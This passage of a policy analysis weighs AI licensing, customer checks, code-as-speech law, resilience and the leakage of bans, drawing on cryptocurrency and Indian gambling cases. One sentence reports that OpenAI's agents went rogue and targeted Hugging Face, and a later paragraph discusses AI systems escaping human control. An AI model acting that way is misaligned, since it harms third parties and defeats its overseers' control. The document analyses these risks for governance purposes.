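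Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts small firms. A company that can spend $50 million on one training run can probably afford to document its owners, and Anderljung and colleagues would subsidise smaller applicants. Regulating the uses of AI instead may also be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, judged that such rules can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often much more so. Those costs would fall on the many businesses that use AI as well as the few that develop it.

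Customer checks can be expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. But they screen vast numbers of customers, so that total is a poor guide to the cost of a licensing scheme that would cover very few.

A newcomer might also have to reveal its plans to a competitor, because some cloud companies develop their own models or have invested in developers. A rival renting from them would have to disclose its owners, its purpose and the size of its runs. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because so few customers are involved. They still want rules to keep providers independent of their customers, and perhaps limits on partnerships between them.

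Subsidies and independence rules can reduce these advantages, but a regulator has a reason to leave some of them in place. The value of a licence, *V* in the condition *p* × *V* > *G*, is higher when competitors can't easily get one. A regulator that issues licences freely lowers *V* and has to compensate with more inspections or heavier fines. A ban can also protect incumbents. The draft superintelligence treaty spares existing models, which would benefit the companies that own them.

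### Thresholds that go out of date

The compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is a problem for licensing thresholds too. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 could be matched with about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a threshold fixed at the old level would miss the newer model. Developers also use more compute to train each model, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months.

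*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers systems that improve after training by using more compute on each problem. A training threshold does not capture these gains. Cloud companies could look for unusual patterns of use, but misuse might not stand out, and some critics argue that customer checks in the cloud conflict with privacy rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that checks by compute providers are necessary but insufficient, partly because people can run open-weight models outside the large cloud companies.

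The usual answer is to keep changing the threshold. Egan and Heim want regular reviews, and Heim and colleagues suggest adding other triggers, such as training on biological data. This deals with better training methods, but a lower threshold brings in smaller companies, which weakens the reply about incumbents. Repeated changes also make planning harder, because a developer may not know whether a project will need a licence by the time it is ready. Nor does changing the threshold affect models that people have already downloaded.

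### Whether regulators can judge

Before refusing a licence, an official has to judge whether a model is dangerous, but the company that built the model knows far more about it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise may come to depend on the industry it oversees. They suggest hiring specialists, consulting independent experts, rotating staff and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they regulated.

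Better staff will not help if nobody has a reliable test. In 2023, methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were at an early stage, and controllability was even harder to test. An authority that refused every application until better tests existed would in effect impose the ban that the draft superintelligence treaty proposes.

Customer checks demand less judgement because a provider mainly has to identify a company and count its chip-hours. Recognising what the chips are doing is harder. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, but researchers had run most of the test jobs themselves, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

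Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a year, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of the frontier runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs along with about 50 other jobs, so roughly five alarms in six would be false. The provider could question 60 customers a year, but it couldn't reasonably cut off 50 innocent ones, so someone would have to review each alarm before a customer lost access.

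## The case against both: punish misuse and strengthen defences

A cloud company that questions suspicious customers will learn nothing about somebody who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, and a ban probably wouldn't find that person either. Encryption advocates, defenders of open-weight models and sceptics of export controls conclude that governments should worry less about who has a technology that can cross borders, and should instead punish people who do harm with it and protect their likely targets. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

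Opponents of both bans and licences argue that determined users will get the technology whatever the law says, so restrictions mostly burden law-abiding users and send customers to foreign suppliers. They conclude that effort should go into prosecuting harmful conduct and hardening targets instead. Even if their premises are true, this conclusion follows only if defenders can keep harm low when anybody can get the technology.

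### Who gets through and who pays

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why enforcement is difficult. Criminals can ignore a licence requirement. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and as training gets cheaper, a government has to watch more places. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

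That claim is too strong for the newest models, which still need huge numbers of scarce chips. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, makes the point more carefully. A government can follow the frontier by watching the largest computing clusters, but keeping a fixed ability out of reach, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, is much harder because the cost of reproducing that ability keeps falling. Fears about terrorists concern fixed abilities, so the first premise is well supported there.

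The harm to law-abiding users became a public dispute in June 2026, when the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and Anthropic shut both down to comply. Nearly 150 security specialists signed a protest letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They complained that people who repair software had lost their best tools, while attackers could find the same flaws with other models, including Chinese ones. But Stamos also said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstrated flaw into a fully autonomous attack, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Attackers therefore had substitutes for finding flaws, but apparently not yet for the most dangerous use. Anthropic had also offered Mythos only to vetted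 users, which is itself a customer check.

James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank, gives the fullest list of complaints that American export controls help foreign suppliers. The United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, so Turkey built its own, which now compete with American ones. When the United States blocked satellite exports, the European Union subsidised its own component makers, and foreign manufacturers advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", or free of American export rules. American encryption firms were also losing business abroad until the government relaxed its controls.

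Lewis chose cases that went badly and did not estimate what would have happened without the controls. Turkey, for example, might have built drones anyway. Two of the examples also support the case for controls. The Soviet Union used imported machine tools to make quieter submarine propellers, which shows that an export can do real military damage. And the United States found that selling satellite pictures as a service gave it more control than selling satellites. Egan and Heim make a similar argument for renting chips to Chinese customers instead of exporting them. Lewis accepts that controls can make an opponent's weapons more expensive and worse, but thinks the gain is too small to justify the damage to American industry.

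### Whether publishing code is speech

Encryption advocates also have a constitutional objection. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that the program was a munition and that he needed a licence to "export" it, a paper describing it and a set of instructions in English. Posting code on the internet could count as exporting it. Bernstein sued, and a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled for him by two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

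The majority first had to decide whether source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is expression. They held that cryptographers use it to state ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code also makes a computer do something, but the majority replied that this function does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

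Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with "national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the President, and no court could review a refusal. The majority held that this licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens.

The ruling was much narrower than "code is speech", as people often summarise it. The majority wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive, and gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that computers run. They also noted that the government might be able to block a publication that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, but it had not argued that in this case. The opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the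 case, and the government settled before that happened (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

Later courts adopted parts of the reasoning. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects source code. A year later the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printed guns, the Third Circuit held that purely functional code with no expressive use falls outside the First Amendment. The files' publisher, Defense Distributed (2026), asked the Supreme Court in August to decide when the amendment covers code.

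For AI, the dispute is over whether a model's trained parameters, or weights, are speech. Rozenshtein thinks they are not, because even a skilled engineer cannot read an idea in them and people share them mainly to run the model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech, though not to escape regulation. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, cited his case in opposing the June 2026 order but accepted that real cyber risks may justify limited rules.

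Bernstein's victory is a bigger problem for licensing than for prohibition. The majority relied on a Supreme Court precedent under which a government may sometimes prohibit a manner of speech outright, provided the rule ignores content. It may not, however, leave permission to an official's unlimited discretion. A licence with published criteria, firm deadlines and a quick appeal to a court might be constitutional. Anderljung and colleagues' licence would need all of these if courts decide that weights are speech. Either way, the objection concerns what an American government may do and doesn't show that a restriction would be ineffective.

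### Punishing conduct and hardening targets

After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the bill as a restriction that Congress sensibly narrowed. The resulting law is an example of punishing misuse, since it leaves the information available and requires prosecutors to prove intent.

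Proponents' main precedent for strengthening defences is computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers took down leading shopping sites. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing software automatically and getting better at distributing repairs. Nobody restricted access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker does.

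This is decent evidence that society can survive open access to a flaw-finding tool. It is weaker evidence about systems that can carry out an entire attack, since the older tools still needed a skilled person to exploit what they found. The two researchers don't expect an easy transition, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended. They want governments to pay experts to attack these systems with AI and repair the flaws they find.

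These critics also acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they describe the American government's record on it as "underwhelming". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged current efforts "uneven and largely untested" in its chapter on resilience. An unfunded defence programme deserves the same scepticism that these critics would have for a ban that exists only on paper.

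### Holding harm down without limiting access

A ban lowers harm by reducing use, and a licence lowers it by supervising use. The case for either can hold even if hospitals stay badly defended. The third approach leaves use alone, so it has to reduce the harm each use does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation the same way, as reducing expected harm while holding fixed which AI abilities exist and how far they have spread.

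Suppose defences in the invented market leave a fraction *d* of the harm from each unsupervised unit. With 100 units in use, total harm under open access is 100*du*. The ban without new defences left 30*u*, so open access does better only if *d* is below 0.3. A licence that removed nine-tenths of the harm from supervised units left 19*u*, so open access does better than that only if *d* is below 0.19.

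Even that flatters the position, because a government can impose a ban and build defences too. Harm under the ban would then be 30*du*, which is less than 100*du* however good the defences are. An opponent of restrictions therefore has to show at least one of three other things:

- The restriction hardly touches harmful use. If all the harm comes from the 30 units that survive the ban, the ban prevents none of it.
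- The restriction destroys benefits worth more than the harm it prevents.
- The restriction weakens the defences. If *d* is 0.2 under open access but 0.8 under the ban, total harm is 20*u* under open access and 24*u* under the ban.

The June letter relied on the last of these, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer further reasons to believe it. If a few companies supply everybody, one flaw in a popular model exposes every product built on it, as happened with worms that attacked Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers can then study the models closely. And a government that relies on keeping a model secret is poorly prepared if somebody steals it.

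These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has shown that they outweigh the protection restrictions give. Others who favour resilience don't claim they do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on open-weight models, holds that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern advanced AI. A government could gather evidence cheaply by paying testers to attack a sample of hospitals and water companies every year with the best models that anyone can download. If the testers succeed less often as the models improve, the defences are improving faster than the attacks.

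### What a delay is worth

Supporters of restrictions can accept that a dangerous ability will eventually spread and still want to delay it. Toner largely agrees. She calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming. Governments can lengthen this buffer by forecasting the ability earlier or slowing its spread.

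If defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts, people are exposed for the difference. With made-up values of 18 months for the defences and 6 for the buffer, the exposure lasts 12 months. A restriction that delays the spread by 6 months halves it. But if the restriction also keeps the best models from defenders, so that their work takes 24 months, the exposure is back to 12 months. If nobody starts work on the defences, the delay only postpones the harm.

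Defences may well take longer to put in place than attacks. An attacker needs only one neglected system, so a hospital has to repair all its systems, and do so without shutting down. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* that there was a "limited window" to strengthen computer security. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

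Kapoor and Narayanan reply that because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, restrictions delay access by a few months at most, so defence is urgent anyway. They grant that limiting access may help in the short run. But they worry that to hold an ability back for years, a government would need power over every release, over open-weight models and perhaps over where researchers may travel, and that the next dual-use technology would bring demands for more. A restriction that expired on a fixed date would partly address this worry, although the government could renew it.

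The two camps disagree less about a short delay than their slogans suggest. A delay of a few months greatly helps a software company that can repair a flaw in weeks, but it does little for a country that needs years to build vaccine factories.

### Harm that nobody can punish or undo

Prosecutors act after the damage is done. The threat of prosecution may deter a fraudster with something to lose, but not someone willing to die in an attack, and an attacker abroad may never face a court. Sometimes no one may have intended a crime. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue in July and targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

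The usual example of irreversible harm is an engineered disease. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker with a recipe still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at each of these steps. Companies that make DNA to order could screen what customers ask for, and officials could track dangerous materials. This is a good reply, but it is no longer a case against restricting access, because screening DNA orders is a customer check on a physical product. At its best, the position moves the control point from the model to the laboratory supplier, which has goods it can withhold.

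How risky that is depends on how far models can replace practical skill. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and that the best models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. Doing well on a written test is different from succeeding in a laboratory, but the result weakens the assumption that a lack of skill will stop amateurs. It also suggests that withholding only the closed model would have achieved little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that from closed ones.

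Punishing misuse and strengthening defences would help much less against an AI system that escapes human control. Toner excludes that danger from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is the right thing to plan for, but they acknowledge that open releases could make one harder to contain. They recommend pursuing openness cautiously and being ready to change course, though changing course would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

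## Do bans end an activity or move it?

China has banned cryptocurrency mining and trading, Nigeria cut cryptocurrency off from its banks for almost three years, and India has banned online games played for money. In all three countries some people carried on in secret or took their business abroad. Researchers have had most success counting the miners, because mining uses enough electricity to show up in provincial statistics.

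### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners use computers to compete at solving a mathematical puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the shared ledger and collects new coins. Miners look for cheap electricity, so nearly 90% of China's Bitcoin mining was in four energy-rich provinces (Xinjiang, Sichuan, Inner Mongolia and Yunnan). On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet announced a crackdown, and within a month all four provinces had issued orders against mining. Electricity companies did much of the enforcement. On 18 June, for example, Sichuan told them to stop supplying mines immediately.

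George and colleagues compared monthly electricity use in these provinces with use in the other 27, from January 2018 to July 2023. They adjusted for weather, the time of year and each province's existing trend, and treated any remaining change in the gap after May 2021 as the effect of the ban. On average, use fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours a month, or 5%, in each mining province. Together, the provinces used 4,679 gigawatt-hours less a month, which was 0.59% of China's electricity use and about as much as Portugal uses in a month. The results changed little when they also adjusted for Covid lockdowns, economic activity (measured by night-time light) and official warnings to provinces that had missed energy targets.

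The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted it) of 669 gigawatt-hours. The fall is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. A second method, which gives more weight to the provinces most like the mining ones, produced a similar fall of 1,039 gigawatt-hours, which was significant at the usual 5% level.

The regional pattern of the fall also doesn't match the reported distribution of mining. Inner Mongolia accounts for about 60% of the fall and Xinjiang for less than 10%. Yet *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) puts Xinjiang's share of Chinese mining at 55% at the start of the 2020 rainy season and Sichuan's at 15%, which leaves at most 30% for Inner Mongolia. The shares varied because miners moved with the seasons, but some of Inner Mongolia's fall may have had another cause, such as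 cuts in other heavy industry.

Much of the displaced equipment went to the United States. George and colleagues estimated that the ban raised Chinese exports of mining equipment to America by about $34 million a month. The extra imports went mainly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Electricity use in each of the five main mining states rose by 416 gigawatt-hours a month, and all of the increase was in commerce and industry. Old coal plants, which were in decline in other states, generated about 10% more power in these five.

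The published leakage rates, 31% for electricity use and 37% for generation from fossil fuels, look too low. They come from a single regression covering both countries. In that regression, the change in a Chinese mining province and the change in an American mining state, each relative to the rest of its country, differ by 1,692 gigawatt-hours. The American change was a rise of 419, so the Chinese fall was 1,692 − 419, or 1,273. George and colleagues used the whole 1,692 as the Chinese fall, which makes the ban look more effective than it was. With 1,273, leakage is (419 × 5) ÷ (1,273 × 4), or 41%. Their separate estimates for the two countries give nearly the same rate.

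| Gigawatt-hours a month | Fall in China | Rise in the United States | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, as published | 6,768 | 2,095 | 31% |
| Electricity use, corrected | 5,092 | 2,095 | 41% |
| Electricity use, separate estimates | 4,679 | 2,078 | 44% |
| Fossil-fuel generation, as published | 5,684 | 2,130 | 37% |
| Fossil-fuel generation, corrected | 3,980 | 2,130 | 54% |

Even the corrected leakage rates are rough. Leakage was 104% if the true fall in China was one standard error smaller than the separate estimate, and 28% if it was one standard error larger.

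The rates also cover only China and the United States. Kazakhstan had 18% of world mining by August 2021, but the study had no monthly figures for electricity use there, or in Russia or Iran. Including those countries could raise the rates. The rates could also be too high, because American mining was already growing fast and some of its later growth would probably have happened without a ban. By Rauchs' figures, the American share of world mining rose from 4.1% in September 2019 to 16.8% in April 2021, while China's fell from 75.5% to 46%.

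### Machines with a second use

Ethereum chose to abandon mining in 2022, but for miners the change worked like a sudden worldwide ban. The network began choosing who verified transactions by how much currency they had pledged as security, so miners' graphics processors no longer earned anything from it.

George and colleagues found that American electricity use dropped immediately, and by more in states with more Ethereum computers. They estimate the drop at 6.8 to 16.6 gigawatt-hours per hour, depending on how many days before and after the change they included. Even the lowest estimate is hard to believe, because it would amount to about 60,000 gigawatt-hours a year in the United States alone. That is several times Ghana's annual electricity use, yet they compare the energy use of all Ethereum mining to Ghana's.

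The finding that miners undid about 30% of the electricity saving is based on computing speed rather than electricity use. Ethereum miners had been making about 830 trillion guesses a second at the puzzle that mining requires. Just after Ethereum stopped using miners, five other currencies together gained 245 trillion guesses a second, about 30% of Ethereum's former speed. But 60 trillion of that gain came from Litecoin and Dogecoin, whose miners mostly use specialised machines rather than graphics processors. Excluding those two currencies lowers the figure to 22%. The currencies also set different puzzles, so equal speeds don't mean equal electricity use.

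Bitcoin mining, which requires specialised machines, did not increase. That supports the claim that Ethereum's miners switched to whatever work their equipment could still do. The 30% figure covers only other currencies in the first weeks, so it misses any processors that miners later sold to gamers or AI developers.

### Mining that stayed in China

Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from its public ledger, so miners cannot hide a fall in it. The total is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it hit a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, so a great many Chinese machines did stop. By 21 December it had reached 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

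By this measure leakage was close to 100% within six months, although some of the recovery came from new machines that miners would have bought anyway. Bitcoin's design encourages this recovery. The network pays miners as a group a roughly fixed number of coins, however many are mining, and it makes the puzzle they solve easier when some leave. A ban in one country therefore raises the earnings of miners elsewhere until more machines join.

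China's share is harder to measure. The Cambridge estimates rely on internet addresses recorded by a few mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power and split the rewards). These pools covered about 37% of the network in 2021. In these estimates, China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021, rose to 22% in September, and was still 21% in January 2022.

Miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many never stopped and spent the summer disguising their location with foreign relay servers. Its data also put 3% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, countries where it knows of no significant mines. Alexander Neumueller, who heads the project, said it was unclear how many Chinese miners had unplugged that summer, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many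 Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

Chinese officials searched for hidden mines by looking for unusual electricity use and for internet addresses linked to mining pools, Forkast reported. Provincial power records are a better guide than internet addresses because a relay server can hide a mine's address but not its electricity use. However, power records miss any mine that runs on an off-grid dam. Some provinces also charged miners more for power. The state's anti-corruption agency warned that some public servants were mining with state resources despite the government's ban.

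Five years after the ban, China is still the third-largest Bitcoin mining country. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, put its share at 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2%. China's computing power is now twice that of the entire network at its low point in 2021, although newer machines use much less electricity for the same work.

China's capacity was about 125 EH/s in mid-2025. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put it at 145 late that year, but it then fell to 115. Philpot attributes part of the decline over the year to enforcement in Xinjiang, but Bitcoin's price had also halved, and mining was shrinking in most countries. These figures come from Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes them as a blend of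 pool data, machine sales and mining software use. They aren't directly comparable with the Cambridge series.

Researchers also disagree about how the ban affected the climate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cited work suggesting that it made Bitcoin dirtier, because miners who had used Chinese hydropower for part of the year moved to places with less of it. George and colleagues studied power stations instead, and found that Chinese hydropower output did not fall when the miners left. Other customers used the electricity, and coal plants generated less. Even with the corrected figures, fossil-fuel generation in the two countries together fell by about 1,850 gigawatt-hours a month. Bitcoin could therefore have become dirtier per coin while total emissions fell, though coal burned for miners in Kazakhstan would offset some of that fall.

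### Trading without exchanges or banks

China restricted trading four years before it restricted mining. In 2017 it banned the exchange of cryptocurrency for yuan, along with initial coin offerings, in which a business raises money by selling new coins. The central bank reported in 2018 that the yuan's share of world Bitcoin trading had fallen from more than 90% to less than 1%.

That overstates the ban's success, partly because the yuan's old share was inflated. The big Chinese exchanges charged no trading fees until January 2017, so traders could pass the same coins back and forth for free. The yuan's share also leaves out Chinese customers' trades in other currencies on foreign exchanges. In August 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that users in China had traded about $90 billion in a single month on Binance, the world's largest exchange. The ban clearly ended open trading on domestic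 exchanges, but nobody knows how much it reduced trading overall, because nobody can say what Chinese investors would have done without it.

In February 2021 Nigeria's central bank told banks to close the accounts of customers who dealt in cryptocurrency. Owning it remained legal, and Nigerians could still trade directly with one another. The buyer sent naira from an ordinary bank account to the seller's, a transfer that a bank would struggle to tell from a payment between friends. An online platform held the coins until the seller confirmed that the money had arrived.

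Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, estimated that Nigerians received $56.7 billion in cryptocurrency in the year to June 2023, when the ban was in force, 9% more than the year before. In December 2023 the central bank reversed its policy and let banks serve licensed cryptocurrency firms, though they still could not trade cryptocurrency for themselves. Chainalysis put the total at roughly $59 billion for the year to June 2024, about half of which fell after the reversal.

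Neither the ban nor its end made an obvious difference to these totals. The totals are a weak test of the ban, because the naira was losing value, which gave Nigerians a growing reason to hold something else. Chainalysis also infers where users live partly from web traffic, which is unreliable when people disguise their location. The ban had a clearer effect on supervision. An exchange's bank account lets officials see many customers' payments in one place, and the ban replaced it with transfers among private individuals.

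### India's ban on money games

*Behavioural Reallocation after the Online Gaming Ban* (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2026) dates the start of India's ban on online money games to 1 October 2025, but reports that most major platforms had stopped handling money by 1 September. It uses the earlier date to separate "before" from "after". Its surveys, for the Indian research and advocacy group CUTS International, covered 3,000 adults who had played online for money before that date, with 1,000 each from Tamil Nadu, Maharashtra and the region around Delhi.

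The share of people who used offshore sites rose from 67.6% to 85.6%. It rose from 68.3% to 82%, or by 13.7 percentage points (20% of the original share), in the Delhi survey, which *Access to Offshore Betting Websites after the Online Gaming Ban* (Banerjee and Banerjee, 2025) reported first.

This does not mean that gambling rose, because everyone in the sample had gambled before the ban and the number of players could only stay the same or fall. In Delhi, 247 people took up offshore sites, 573 kept using them, 110 gave them up and 70 never used them. If the 180 people in the last two groups did not turn to illegal games in India, 18% of the players had stopped gambling. Across all three surveys, the figure is 14%.

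The spending answers allow a rough estimate of leakage. Respondents chose a monthly band, such as ₹1,000 to ₹4,999. If each person spent the midpoint of their band, and those in the open-ended top band spent ₹25,000, the 1,000 Delhi players spent about ₹5.0 million a month on domestic sites and ₹1.6 million on offshore sites before the ban. After the ban, they spent about ₹5.2 million a month offshore.

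| | Offshore users before | Offshore users after | Change in total spending | Leakage rate for spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi region | 68.3% | 82.0% | −22% | 72% |
| Tamil Nadu | 67.8% | 83.0% | −28% | 65% |
| Maharashtra | 66.7% | 91.7% | Unreliable data | Unreliable data |

Using the bottom or the top of every band instead gives a leakage rate between 64% and 90% for Delhi, and between 63% and 69% for Tamil Nadu. Under each of these assumptions, players spent less in total than before, and most of the money they had spent on domestic sites moved offshore.

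Maharashtra is missing from the calculation because its figures conflict. In the text, 48% of offshore players were in the lowest spending band before the ban, but in the accompanying table only 15% were. The report also gives the same test statistic, 384.03, for three different tables, which suggests a copying error.

The Delhi report warned that offshore gambling had become more intense. The share of offshore users who played daily rose from 3.4% to 42.3%, and the share with sessions over two hours rose from 3.4% to 44%. But these figures leave out time spent on domestic sites before the ban. In their later report, Banerjee and Banerjee concluded that players had moved existing habits offshore, which they called consolidation rather than escalation.

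Heavy spenders seem to have persisted more than light ones. In Delhi, 91 people had been spending at least ₹10,000 a month on domestic sites, and after the ban 111 spent that much offshore. The number who spent less than ₹5,000 fell from 687 to 493. Some people had split their money between domestic and offshore sites, so there were probably more than 91 heavy spenders before the ban. Still, if the worst losses fall on heavy players, a 22% cut in spending could reduce harm by much less than 22%.

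### What the Indian surveys leave out

The surveys probably overstate how many players moved offshore. The researchers found people through referrals and a database from earlier work on online gamers, and in Delhi they sought former players who might have continued offshore. Players who had lost interest were presumably harder to find and less willing to answer. Nearly three-quarters of the Delhi respondents lived in households with at least ₹100,000 a month, and 93% were men. A statistical test showed that the shift within this sample was very unlikely to be chance, but the test doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

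Both reports acknowledge support from MSL, a communications consultancy. Such consultancies usually act for clients, but the acknowledgements name none. CUTS also recommends bringing platforms under domestic rules, and evidence of leakage supports that recommendation. The funding and the recommendation don't make the survey answers false, but they are a good reason to want a second survey with different funding. The reports do publish enough data to show the fall in total spending, which their summaries omit.

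The interviews also took place early, between November 2025 and January 2026, within five months of the platforms' withdrawal. The government had published draft rules for consultation only that autumn. By January it had blocked more than 7,800 gambling links, but operators can open copies of a blocked site at new addresses, and players were sharing links on Telegram and WhatsApp. Leakage could fall as enforcement improves, or rise as more players learn where to find the sites.

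A survey of former players also excludes people who had never played before the ban. Legal platforms could recruit new customers through advertising, and some people who would have started playing in 2026 may now never do so. Over a decade, that could be the ban's largest benefit. But offshore sites may also attract first-time players, whom the survey would leave out too.

Payment records would be much better evidence. Players told the researchers that they paid offshore sites by bank transfer and UPI, India's instant payment system, sometimes through intermediaries' accounts. Indian banks should therefore have records of many of these payments, as well as of earlier payments to domestic gaming companies. Investigators could compare the domestic payments made before September 2025 with later payments to accounts they have linked to offshore sites. Website traffic would be weaker evidence,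 because the sites' addresses keep changing and visits do not measure how much anyone staked.

### When a leaky ban still reduces harm

The leakage rate gives a simple test of whether a ban was worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of enforcement and the benefits people lost. Suppose each unit of activity that the ban removes did harm *s*, and each unit that reappears elsewhere does harm *u*. With a leakage rate of *L*, total harm falls only if

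*s* ÷ *u* > *L*.

The corrected *L* for fossil-fuel generation, the relevant measure for mining's carbon emissions, is 54%. American fossil-fuel power would therefore have to emit almost twice as much carbon per unit of electricity as Chinese fossil-fuel power to cancel the cut in emissions. Both countries relied heavily on coal for this power, so the ban probably reduced emissions over the next two years, unless a lot of mining moved to Kazakhstan and other places where the study could not count it. The ban reduced Bitcoin mining itself much less, since mining worldwide had nearly recovered by the end of 2021.

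For India, *L* was about 65% to 72% among the players surveyed, so the ban reduced the harm they suffered only if a rupee spent on a domestic site had done more than 65% to 72% as much harm as a rupee spent offshore. Pathak and his co-authors accuse the domestic companies of depending on heavy losers for revenue. If that is right, the two kinds of site may have been almost equally harmful, and the ban may have helped. But if domestic companies paid winnings reliably and dealt with complaints, while offshore sites did neither, the ban could have increased total harm even though people gambled less.

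## Do licensed gambling markets draw players from unlicensed sites?

After India banned online money games, more of the players surveyed used offshore sites. Several European countries have instead licensed online gambling to draw players away from such sites, and Sweden appears to have succeeded. Before it opened its market to licensed competition in 2019, licensed firms took well under half of the money in the competitive part of the market, mainly online casinos and betting. In 2025 they took about 84%, according to the regulator Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026). That is still below the government's 90% target, which SBC News' *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation* (2025) also reported as unmet.

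Some of the rise occurred without players changing sites, because the sites they already used obtained licences. LeoVegas, for example, had served Swedes from Malta and obtained a Swedish licence for the new market. But Swedes also have reasons to prefer licensed sites. In Spelinspektionen's survey *Allmänheten om spel 2024* (2025), 65% said they played only on sites with a Swedish licence. Their main reasons were the risk that other sites would not pay out (44%) and unsafe handling of personal data (37%).

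### How regulators estimate a hidden market

Licensed firms report their revenue to the authorities. Unlicensed firms don't, so every channelisation rate depends on an estimate of the missing part.

One method is to ask players. In early 2026, Spelinspektionen commissioned a survey of 6,744 adults, which asked gamblers where they had last played and how much they had staked. Licensed firms received 89% of the money in the competitive market. Players often don't know whether a site has a licence, so the regulator corrected answers that contradicted the name of the site. Few respondents had used unlicensed sites, which was harder to correct for, and one big stake among them can move the result. The licensed share was 98% for betting and about 93% for online casinos, which together make up nearly all of the licensed competitive market. The overall share is lower than both, which suggests that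 a few large stakes elsewhere, perhaps in illegal poker clubs, pulled it down.

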